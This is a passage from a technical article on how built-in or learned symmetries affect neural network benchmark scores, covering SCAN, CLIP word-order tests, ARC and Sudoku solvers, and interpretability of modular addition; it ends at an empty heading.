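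Newer evaluations use many graphs at once, which introduces another kind of overlap. *SEMMA* (2025) tests on 57 graphs, following the evaluation of an earlier model called ULTRA. For 30 of the 54 datasets in ULTRA's evaluation, at least one triple from the test graph was also in the pretraining data. Such repetition would help a model with or without a built-in symmetry.

*Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests direction explicitly, using a benchmark of 5,457 sentences for language models. The benchmark has separate labels for the relation from the first entity to the second and the relation from the second to the first. A model with DistMult's symmetry could not tell the two directions apart.

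## Do sequence models that treat words or positions alike learn to compose them?

"The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words. To tell them apart, a model has to combine the words according to their roles, which is called composition. Two symmetries can produce high scores on tests of composition. If a model treats "walk" and "jump" as interchangeable, whatever it learns about one also applies to the other. A model that treats positions as interchangeable ignores word order, but it can still score well on tests that don't depend on order.

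### The SCAN commands

In SCAN, a benchmark from 2018, a network translates commands in a tiny version of English into sequences of actions. "Walk and jump twice" becomes WALK JUMP JUMP, and "jump left after walk" becomes WALK LTURN JUMP. The commands are split into training and test sets in several ways, each meant to test a different kind of generalization. In the add-jump split, the training set contains "jump" only as a standalone command, and the test set contains it in combinations such as "jump twice". In the around-right split, the phrase "around right" never appears in training, although "around left" does. In the length split, the training commands produce short action sequences and the test commands produce longer ones.

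Ordinary networks fail these tests. In *Equi-Tuning*, Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. On the add-jump split, it got 99.1 per cent of the validation commands right but none of the test commands.

### From "walk twice" to "jump twice"

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, proposed that composition in language is a form of equivariance. Let t exchange "walk" and "jump" in commands, and WALK and JUMP in action sequences. Once an equivariant network f has learned to translate "walk twice" as WALK WALK,

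f(jump twice) = t·f(walk twice) = t·(WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP

Gordon and colleagues built a symmetry between words into each part of a recurrent network. The network can therefore handle "jump twice" without seeing examples of it or training further.

Basu and colleagues added the symmetry to an LSTM that was already trained. Their version runs the LSTM on "jump twice" and on "run twice", exchanges JUMP and RUN in the second output, and averages the two, just as test-time averaging does. They then trained the combined model for another 10,000 steps on the original training set, which still had no combinations with "jump". *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (2023) reports that a related method, equizero, did better than both the plain LSTM and the averaged one without any extra training.

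The model in White and Cotterell (2022), *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, has two parts. The first selects the input word each action should come from, using only word classes, so it receives "walk left after run" as "verb, direction, after, verb". The second translates the selected word and is equivariant to exchanging verbs. The table gives test accuracy for these models and for two others that White and Cotterell list. The alignment model in the fifth row also separates the order of the actions from their meaning, but without an exact word symmetry. The memory-augmented model learns which operations particular phrases describe.

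| Model | Word symmetry | Add jump | Around right | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM (Basu and colleagues) | No | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| Averaged LSTM (Basu and colleagues) | Yes | 97.9% | 95.7% | – |
| Gordon and colleagues | Yes | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% |
| White and Cotterell | Yes | 100% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Alignment model (2019) | No | 91.0% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| Memory-augmented model (2020) | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |

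### How many test commands the symmetry answers

SCAN's grammar is small enough that we can calculate what a symmetric memoriser would score. A command has one clause, or two joined by "and" or "after", and each clause contains at most one of the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". Basu and colleagues exchanged only "jump" and "run". This turns the test command "jump twice and walk" into "run twice and walk", which is in the training set. But it turns "jump and run" into "run and jump", which is also a test command, so the symmetry doesn't help there. Each verb can form 21 clauses, so with two clause orders and two conjunctions, 2 × 2 × 21 × 21 = 1,764 of the 7,706 test commands contain both verbs. Orbit coverage is therefore 77 per cent.

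The averaged LSTM scored 97.9 per cent, so it must have got at least 91 per cent of the commands the symmetry doesn't cover right. It had learned something about joining two clauses beyond what the symmetry provides. In the around-right split, exchanging "left" and "right" covers about 84 per cent of the test, and the averaged LSTM scored 95.7 per cent.

White and Cotterell used a larger group for the add-jump split, one that cycles all four verbs, so that "walk" becomes "look", "look" becomes "run", "run" becomes "jump" and "jump" becomes "walk". Two steps turn "jump and run" into "look and walk", which is a training command. Every test command can be turned into one without "jump" in this way, so a symmetric memoriser that stored the whole training set would score 100 per cent. Their perfect score on add-jump is therefore weaker evidence of composition than the lower score of Basu and colleagues.

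There are 16 ways to choose the two verbs in a command such as "walk right thrice after run", and the cycle divides them into four orbits of four. During training, White and Cotterell checked which of the 16 commands received exactly the same probability for their correct translations. At first the probabilities matched only within each orbit, where the symmetry requires it, but later all 16 were the same. The model had come to treat each verb as replaceable independently of the other. They proved that this follows once the model is certain which input word each action comes from, which it has to learn from data.

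### What the length split adds

Swapping verbs or directions never changes how many actions a command produces, so the length split is orbit-disjoint for these symmetries, and a symmetric memoriser would have to guess. Gordon and colleagues' model scored 99.1 per cent on add-jump but 15.9 per cent on length, close to the 15.2 per cent of the alignment model without the symmetry. White and Cotterell's model scored higher on length, at 28.5 per cent. The verb symmetry is unlikely to explain the difference, because Gordon and colleagues' model had it too. A more plausible explanation is the way White and Cotterell's model aligns actions with words.

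White and Cotterell did not expect the symmetry to help here. They intend it for understanding new combinations of familiar parts, which they distinguish from other kinds of generalization. A defender of Gordon and colleagues' proposal could limit it in the same way. A recurrent network might also fail on long commands for reasons unrelated to composition, such as stopping too early. But the memory-augmented model scored 100 per cent on the length split, which shows that the training commands contain enough information to solve it.

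The proposal does describe something people do. White and Cotterell point out that someone who has never met the verb "to blick" still knows that "blick twice" means blicking two times. Equivariance captures this exactly, and adding it raised an LSTM's score from 0 to 97.9 per cent. But equivariance leaves out what "twice" means, because no reversible exchange of words turns "walk" into "walk twice". A network has to learn from examples that "twice" repeats an action, and the symmetry only extends what it learned from one verb to the rest, so composition in SCAN needs both the examples and the symmetry.

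The designer of an equivariant network also builds in part of what the add-jump split was meant to test, which is whether a network can infer from a single example that "jump" behaves like "walk". The network's score therefore overstates how well it makes that inference, but not how well it translates commands. Each additional kind of interchangeability needs its own symmetry. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) uses a combined group of eight transformations and tests models on a variant of SCAN with three test splits. Models without the symmetries again did very well in training but failed the tests.

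Outside artificial languages, nobody has a complete list of which words are interchangeable, which White and Cotterell call a key limitation. *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance* (2024) argues that groups of transformations are not enough for composition in language, where rules are often implicit and have exceptions. It proposes a broader class of grammar-like rules and a way to measure how far a model departs from each rule.

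### Captions with their words shuffled

Practical transformers nearly always have position information, so if one still does well on shuffled text, the cause must be its training or the test.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, studied four models from 2021 and 2022 that match pictures with captions. A bag of words keeps a text's words but not their order. The usual test for such models is retrieval, which means finding a picture's caption among thousands. The table shows how often the models ranked a correct caption first, before and after the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption. COCO and Flickr30k are standard collections of captioned photographs.

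| Model | COCO | COCO, shuffled | Flickr30k | Flickr30k, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 81.4% | 69.0% | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| X-VLM | 79.1% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 86.9% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 34.1% | 78.4% | 58.7% |
| Flava | 45.4% | 33.8% | 70.7% | 50.4% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal, but that understates CLIP's loss of a third of its score on COCO. Still, the models kept between 68 and 93 per cent of their accuracy without any word order, on a test where random guessing almost never succeeds. Models can do retrieval without word order because few captions in these collections contain the same words in a different order. If only one picture shows a horse, some grass and a red barn, the words alone identify it.

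Part of the loss may come from the strangeness of shuffled text rather than from the missing information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, which helps separate the two because the captions stayed fairly grammatical, as in "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". BLIP's score on COCO still fell to 71.0 per cent, nearly as low as the 69.0 per cent for full shuffling. BLIP therefore seems to make some use of which adjective goes with which noun.

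The ARO benchmark tests sensitivity to word order directly, with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model is given a picture and has to choose between a caption and its reversal, such as the two sentences about the horse and the grass. CLIP was right 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In another part, the model had to choose whether a picture showed "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 62 per cent on these, compared with 88 for BLIP. Flava scored only 25 per cent on the reversed relations. A model that ignored order would give both captions the same score and be right half the time, so Flava must have been using word order in a way that favoured the wrong caption.

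CLIP is trained on a retrieval task, matching each picture in a batch with its own caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that this did little to make CLIP learn word order, since the words alone are usually enough to find the right caption. To test this, they trained CLIP further on COCO, adding wrong captions made by swapping words or phrases in the right ones and putting similar-looking pictures in the same batch. Accuracy rose from 63 to 81 per cent on reversed relations, from 62 to 71 per cent on swapped attributes, and from 46 to 86 per cent on a task with four scrambled versions of each COCO caption. The last gain is the least convincing, because a model can reject a scrambled caption as bad English without using the picture. Together, though, the gains show that the architecture could represent word order and that the original training had not required it.

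*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether CLIP could choose between captions such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". CLIP was right 50 to 56 per cent of the time on three datasets of artificial scenes. But linear classifiers, trained separately on CLIP's internal representations of the picture and of the caption, could identify which colour belonged to which object. Both representations therefore contain the information, but CLIP doesn't use it when comparing them, so a bag-of-words score doesn't prove that a model has discarded word order.

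Text-only tests have had the same weakness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that training the language model BERT on shuffled sentences barely affected its later performance on standard tasks. They also cite a finding from the same year that models could solve some tasks in GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, without word order. A high score on such a task can't show that a model composes words into sentences.

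### Counting instead of tracking

For some tasks, ignoring order is correct. For example, a sequence of 0s and 1s might control a light switch, with each 1 flipping the switch and each 0 leaving it alone. To tell whether the switch ends up flipped, one can follow it step by step or check whether the number of 1s is odd. Counting works because the updates commute, meaning their order doesn't affect the result.

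Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this task and 18 others in which a machine with a limited number of states updates its state after each symbol. They define a shortcut as a solution that needs far fewer layers than there are steps. The switch needs one transformer layer. Attention weights all the symbols so far equally, which gives the share of 1s and hence their number. The rest of the layer computes whether that number is odd.

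Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences of 100 symbols and tested them on new ones. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every task. Because training included at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, they conclude that brute-force memorisation can't solve the task. Their argument rules out memorising whole sequences, but a model that has learned to ignore order can memorise far fewer answers. Reordering divides the sequences for the switch task into 101 orbits, one for each number of 1s from 0 to 100, so such a model needs only 101 answers. Nearly every random test sequence will have a number of 1s that appeared in training.

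Such a model should fail on unfamiliar counts. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, only about one sequence in 3.5 million has 75 or more 1s, so a training set of a million would probably contain none. When Liu, Ash and colleagues varied the proportion of 1s in the test sequences, accuracy dropped as that proportion moved away from one half. The errors depended on how rare the count had been in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, which updates a running state, stayed 100 per cent accurate in both tests.

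This is good evidence that the transformers counted and then looked up the answer, though Liu, Ash and colleagues don't claim to have found the full mechanism. The symmetry was learned, since the models had position encodings and could have used them. Counting is a valid way to follow the switch, but the lookup is the weak point because it covers only the counts seen in training. Liu, Ash and colleagues avoided the failures by training transformers to write out the intermediate states and to concentrate on recent symbols. Those models handled both unusual counts and longer sequences.

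Counting updates doesn't work when their order matters, as with rearrangements of five objects. Transformers still exceeded 99 per cent on this task, but they needed more layers. In theory, a network can merge neighbouring updates into pairs, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 updates. This shortcut preserves the order of the updates without applying them one at a time. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists an open question about when transformers learn shortcuts based on a task's algebraic structure instead of merging updates step by step or in pairs.

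### A symmetry that hides the rule

A learner can also treat things alike that the task requires it to distinguish, as with the made-up language whose valid words are two matching letters. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari need only one line to prove that some learners trained without Y and Z can't tell YY from YZ. Let σ exchange Y and Z when they come second in a word, so that it turns YY into YZ, and let L(D, w) be the average score that a learner gives word w after training on data D. Then

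L(D, YY) = L(σD, YZ) = L(D, YZ)

The first step holds if the learner treats Y and Z alike as second letters, so that swapping them in both the data and the question changes nothing. The second step holds because no training word has Y or Z in second place, so σ does not change the data.

An ordinary network satisfies the first condition if it has a separate input for each letter in each position. The inputs for Y and Z in second place are never active in training, so the examples provide no information about the weights attached to them. In 40 runs of a network with one hidden layer, Tupper and Shahriari found average scores of about 0.3 for YY and ZZ and nearly 1 for AA.

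The result depends on how the letters are encoded and on the network's architecture. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) extends the proof to deep networks trained by backpropagation and finds that encodings in which letters share features allow partial generalization. With shared features, the network learns something about Y from other letters, and exchanging Y and Z is no longer a symmetry of its training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that simple feedforward networks fail on a related family of tasks with unseen symbols, while transformers can succeed. The feedforward networks could represent the right answer with suitable weights, but training doesn't produce those weights.

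The harmful symmetry changes one letter of a word without the other. Replacing verbs independently was right for SCAN, where "walk and run" and "jump and run" follow the same pattern, but it breaks a rule about whether two letters match. Renaming a letter wherever it occurs preserves the rule, and a model invariant to all such renamings has only two orbits to learn, the 26 valid words and the 650 invalid ones. A symmetric memoriser with this design trained on AA and AB could classify every other word correctly, because its designer had already built in the distinction between matching and non-matching letters.

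## What do transformed copies contribute to scores on ARC and Sudoku puzzles?

Many puzzles keep the same rules when a symbol is renamed everywhere it occurs, as did the language of matching letters. Several small neural networks use this symmetry to solve Sudoku and a set of visual puzzles called ARC. Their test puzzles are generally not transformed copies of their training puzzles, so a symmetric memoriser would solve almost none of them, and the symmetry must help in some other way.

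### The symmetries of the two puzzles

In a solved Sudoku, every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Relabelling the digits gives another valid puzzle, and there are 9! = 362,880 possible relabellings. A player can also exchange rows within a band of three, exchange whole bands, do the same with columns, or swap rows with columns. These moves give 3,359,232 rearrangements. Combined with the relabellings, they mean one puzzle can have about 1.2 trillion equivalent versions.

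An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The solver usually gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right. Rotating or reflecting all the grids, or swapping colours throughout, gives an equivalent puzzle whose rule changes in the same way, so "move each shape right" might become "move each shape down". With black fixed as the background, there are 8 × 9!, or about 2.9 million, such transformations.

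None of the ARC scores discussed below was a record. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) lists a 2024 score of 87.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the original version. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.0 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the competition. The small networks below are interesting mainly because they need so little data and so few weights to score between 20 and 45 per cent on the first version and at most 8 per cent on the second.

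A solver can have the puzzles' symmetries built into its architecture, train on transformed copies, or vote. To vote, it solves many transformed copies of a test puzzle, undoes the transformation in each answer, and submits the most common result.

### A Sudoku test without shared orbits

The clearest measurement of what symmetry adds comes from Pellizzoni and Weber (2026), in *SCONE*. Their solver treats Sudoku as a graph in which cells are nodes, digits are colours, and links join cells that must differ. It fills in one cell at a time, and a message-passing network scores the possible digits again after most moves. For each cell, the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each digit i, and it updates them with layers of the form

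L(H)[i] = W₁H[i] + W₂ΣⱼH[j] + b

H[i] is the list for digit i, the sum runs over all the digits, and W₁, W₂ and b are learned parameters. These parameters are the same for every digit, so relabelling the digits only reorders the lists.

The main dataset contains all the known non-equivalent 17-clue puzzles, so however it is split, no test puzzle is a transformed copy of a training puzzle. With 100 training puzzles, the solver with built-in digit symmetry got 49 per cent of the test puzzles right, compared with 2 per cent for a version without it. Training that version on relabelled copies narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial even with the largest training set.

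The symmetry helps because different puzzles contain many of the same small problems. A 5 in a row rules out another 5 in that row, and the same is true of every other digit. An ordinary network has separate weights for each digit and may have to learn this nine times, while the symmetric network learns it once. Pellizzoni and Weber proved that digit symmetry reduces the number of distinct solvable positions by a factor of at least 560. This is less than 362,880, the number of ways to relabel nine digits, because they already count rearranged grids as the same, and some relabellings have the same effect as a rearrangement.

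They also replaced the network's scores with a simple rule that picks the digit causing the fewest conflicts. The solver then solved far fewer Sudokus, even when it could explore several partial solutions at once. The two comparisons measure the contributions of digit symmetry and the learned scores separately, and both are large.

### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score

Guan Wang and colleagues released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million weights and two modules, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one meant for details. An outer loop feeds the model's results back into it to refine its answer. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and credited the brain-inspired hierarchy for it.

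ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this explanation by changing one component at a time. HRM scored 32 per cent on a hidden set of puzzles, a larger drop than usual but smaller than ARC Prize would expect from overfitting. The experiments in the table used the public evaluation puzzles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
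| One refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubled |
| Training on only the 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 transformed copies per puzzle instead of 1,000 | Nearly the same score |
| 30 transformed copies per puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The hierarchy therefore contributed little to the score, while repeated refinement helped a lot, especially during training. When tested with a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with only one.

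HRM trains on the evaluation puzzles' example pairs, whose answers every solver may see, but never on the test answers. It needs this training because it doesn't receive the examples when it solves a puzzle. It receives only the new grid and an ID for the puzzle and the transformation applied to it, so it has to learn during training which rule goes with each ID.

The evidence on symmetry is weaker. ARC Prize found that training on transformed copies was critical and that the number of copies used for voting mattered less. But it didn't establish whether rotations or colour swaps accounted for most of the benefit. It also had no control with incorrect symmetries, such as copies that change the colours inconsistently between a puzzle's grids. The experiments isolate the effect of the hierarchy, but they can't show how much of the copies' benefit came from the correct symmetries and how much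 from more varied training data.

### The Tiny Recursive Model and voting

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that alternately updates its working notes and its proposed answer. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million weights and scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A variant with 5 million weights solved 87.4 per cent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a difficult collection on which HRM solved 55.0 per cent. Using fewer rounds of updates lowered this to 73.7 per cent, and training through only the last updates lowered it to 56.5 per cent. A version with more sets of working notes scored 77.6 per cent (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026). These comparisons support the recursive design, but they don't test how much symmetry contributes.

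*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of voting on the score of a published version of TRM. The model solved 29.25 per cent of 400 puzzles when it saw each one once, and 40.00 per cent when it voted over 1,000 transformed copies of each, a difference of 43 puzzles.

If TRM were exactly equivariant, all 1,000 votes would be the same and voting would change nothing. The gain therefore shows that TRM had not fully learned the symmetries, even though it had trained on many transformed copies. Voting makes up for this when wrong answers vary more than right ones. If 300 copies lead to the correct grid and the other 700 lead to many different wrong grids, the correct grid wins. TRM also has a learned ID for each puzzle. If each copy has its own ID, as in HRM, some of the gain may come from combining 1,000 separately learned descriptions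 of the rule.

Extra recursion steps at test time raised accuracy much less than voting did. With voting throughout, accuracy was 38.25 per cent after the first step and 40.50 after the fourth. Recursion may still help through training, since TRM also trained with it and HRM benefited mainly from refinement in training. But the 40 per cent score overstates how well TRM can solve a puzzle from a single copy.

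Roye-Azar and colleagues compared 1,000 votes with one, whereas ARC Prize varied the number of votes and found that voting mattered little for HRM. The results seem to conflict, but both could hold if most of the benefit comes from the first few votes or if the two models differ.

When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or random ID, its score fell to zero. This is expected if the model gets its information about the rule from the ID. It means that TRM can't solve a new puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples, but it doesn't imply that TRM had memorised test answers.

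### Sudoku grids of other sizes

HRM and TRM learn a separate list of numbers for each digit, so they can't process a 16 by 16 Sudoku, which has 16 symbols. *G-RRM* (2026) points out that training on relabelled copies doesn't help, because the new symbols still have no learned lists. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* with SE-RRM, a model with 2 million weights. It uses the same list for every digit and an extra dimension to track where each digit is.

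All three models were trained on 1,000 ordinary Sudokus, with 1,000 transformed copies of each, and then tested on puzzles of other sizes without further training. "Cells" is the share of blank cells filled correctly.

| Model | 4×4 solved | 4×4 cells | 9×9 solved | 16×16 cells | 25×25 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0% | 29.2% | 63.5% | – | – |
| TRM | 0% | 45.9% | 71.9% | – | – |
| SE-RRM | 95.5% | 99.2% | 93.7% | 52.0% | 31.5% |

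SE-RRM solved none of the 216 puzzles of size 16 by 16 and none of the 42 of size 25 by 25. Freinschlag and colleagues note that it filled far more cells correctly than random choice would. But random choice is a weak baseline, because the clues rule out many digits for each cell. A fairer baseline would be a random choice among the digits not yet in the cell's row, column or box.

The 4 by 4 result is better evidence that SE-RRM learned something general about Sudoku, since 4 by 4 grids have different boxes as well as fewer digits. But it doesn't establish that digit symmetry made the difference. SE-RRM encodes a cell's row and column separately, while the TRM in the table numbers the cells in a single sequence. In that sequence, the cell directly below another is nine places later in a 9 by 9 grid but four places later in a 4 by 4 grid. TRM could have learned correct rules for columns in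 9 by 9 grids and still applied them to the wrong cells in 4 by 4 grids.

On 9 by 9 puzzles, Freinschlag and colleagues tested the symmetry more directly by letting SE-RRM learn a different list for each digit. Its score fell from 93.7 to 89.7 per cent, so exact symmetry accounts for about 4 points of its 22-point lead over TRM. Symmetry probably contributes more than that in total, because the altered model still processed all the digits with the same layers. SE-RRM also depended heavily on refinement, solving only 16 per cent of the puzzles after one step, compared with 93.7 per cent after 16 and 98.8 per cent after 128.

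On ARC-AGI-1, SE-RRM scored 45.3 per cent using only the eight turns and reflections as copies, about the same as TRM with 1,000 copies. Built-in colour symmetry seems to have replaced the recoloured copies without much improvement. Freinschlag and colleagues also compared SE-RRM with a TRM that used SE-RRM's training settings and scored 32.3 per cent. The 13-point gap overstates the value of symmetry, because TRM did poorly with those settings and reached 44.6 per cent with its own.

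A maze test served as a control in which the built-in symmetry did not fit the task, because walls, open squares, the start and the goal are not interchangeable. SE-RRM solved no mazes with the symmetry enforced and 88.8 per cent without it.

Pellizzoni and Weber's solver also uses the same weights for any number of symbols. A single version trained on artificial graphs coloured nine exam-timetabling graphs and three chessboard graphs without a conflict. In a separate test, their solver trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme and solved all 4,000 test puzzles, while TRM solved 94.9 per cent. Their solver needed search to get the perfect score, keeping up to 256 partial solutions at a time for the hardest puzzles.

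### CompressARC and the cost of breaking a symmetry

Liao and Gu's CompressARC trains only on the ARC puzzle it has to solve. It has 76,000 weights, which start out random, and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. Because it trains on no other puzzle, its training data can't contain a transformed copy of the test.

CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. Its network turns random noise z into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer, and training minimises

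KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a useful z instead of plain noise, where μ and Σ are the mean and spread of z learned in training. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. No term covers the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever its short description of the other grids produces. Liao and Gu leave the size of the weights out of the count, which they concede is "somewhat reckless".

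CompressARC's network is designed to be equivariant to colour swaps, rotations, reflections and changes in the order of the examples, although one layer is not fully symmetric. When the network's input z is plain noise, every transformed version of a puzzle is therefore equally likely, and z has to contain extra information to favour one version. For example, singling out one of eight interchangeable colours takes at least log₂ 8 = 3 more bits than treating them all alike. The symmetry thus biases CompressARC towards rules that make few arbitrary distinctions.

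In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, nearly all the information in z was in four parts, which included the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table linking directions to colours. This is good evidence that CompressARC had found the rule for this puzzle, but Liao and Gu describe the run as lucky. In some other runs, one of the four parts lost its information, and the answer was usually wrong.

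CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the easier training puzzles. A U-Net trained under the same restriction solved 0.75 per cent of the evaluation puzzles. Its score on the training puzzles fell from 2.5 to 1 per cent when Liao and Gu added transformed copies. Comparing CompressARC with the U-Net can't isolate the effect of symmetry, because CompressARC also has a different training objective and many layers designed for ARC. Isolating that effect would require removing CompressARC's equivariance and keeping everything else the same.

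*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, calls the generalization of such a compact network "remarkable". But the weight count leaves out what Liao and Gu built into the design, which they refined using the training puzzles. They believe that specific layers give CompressARC abilities such as cropping, filling in gaps and joining dots with lines. It can't count, extend patterns over long distances, or solve puzzles whose rule is to rotate or reflect a shape. Building in rotation and reflection doesn't provide this last ability, because equivariance only ensures that turning every grid in a puzzle turns the answer too. These puzzles require the network to turn a shape while the rest of the puzzle stays as it is.

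## When a model scores 100 per cent, how can one tell which algorithm it runs?

A perfect held-out score rules out a symmetric memoriser if the training set misses some orbits, as it does when a network learns addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the pairs. But several algorithms could still produce that score. To find out which one a network uses, researchers have to look inside it, and even for very small networks they have disagreed about what they found.

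### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs for p = 113 and worked out its algorithm from its weights. The transformer places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The embeddings store the cosine and sine of each angle, and the later layers combine them using two standard identities:

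cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c then receives the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

On a 12-hour clock face, each step is 30 degrees. The number 5 is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5, and 9 is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which correspond to 60 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct, since 5 + 9 = 14, which is 2 on a clock. The answer 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

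With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The transformer widened this gap by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14, but if all five circles count equally, its total is only 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

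Regular wave patterns in a network's weights could be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss (the error that training minimises) considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. They also found ten directions in the network's internal activity that carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies. Removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines left the accuracy unchanged.

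The same method showed that the algorithm began to form long before the held-out score improved. From about epoch 1,400, the network's performance on its training data depended increasingly on the five frequencies, but its held-out loss stayed high until about epoch 9,400. A network with a low held-out score may therefore have learned something general.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that networks can use circles in more than one way. One method, which they call the Clock, adds angles. This requires multiplying sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention can do. So they also trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight regardless of their values.

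They concluded that this network uses a different method, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the clock face, the midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. Other pairs with the same sum, such as 6 + 8 and 4 + 10, have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find the right slice of the circle.

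This method fails if the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the sums are different. The scores for an answer c on one circle are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

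Both methods treat 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 alike, so one can't tell them apart by swapping the inputs. Zhong and colleagues used two other measures.

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each input's embedding. It is the average cosine similarity, over 100 random combinations of inputs a and b and answer c, between the gradient of c's score with respect to a's embedding and the gradient with respect to b's. In the Pizza, the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the average is 1. For an ideal Clock on one circle, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages about zero.

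*Distance irrelevance* measures whether the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues grouped all the pairs by the difference a − b and calculated

average standard deviation of the score within groups / standard deviation over all pairs

A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs almost determines the score, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor. They found that values from 0 to 0.4 were typical of the Pizza and values from 0.4 to 1 were typical of the Clock.

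| | Standard attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Constant attention adds the two embeddings, so much of the 99.4 per cent comes from the architecture rather than what the network learned. Distance irrelevance is better evidence of a learned method. The standard network's 33.4 per cent is also well above the roughly zero expected of an ideal Clock.

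Most of the networks fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others reached 100 per cent validation accuracy with lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left these cases for future study.

### One algorithm or two?

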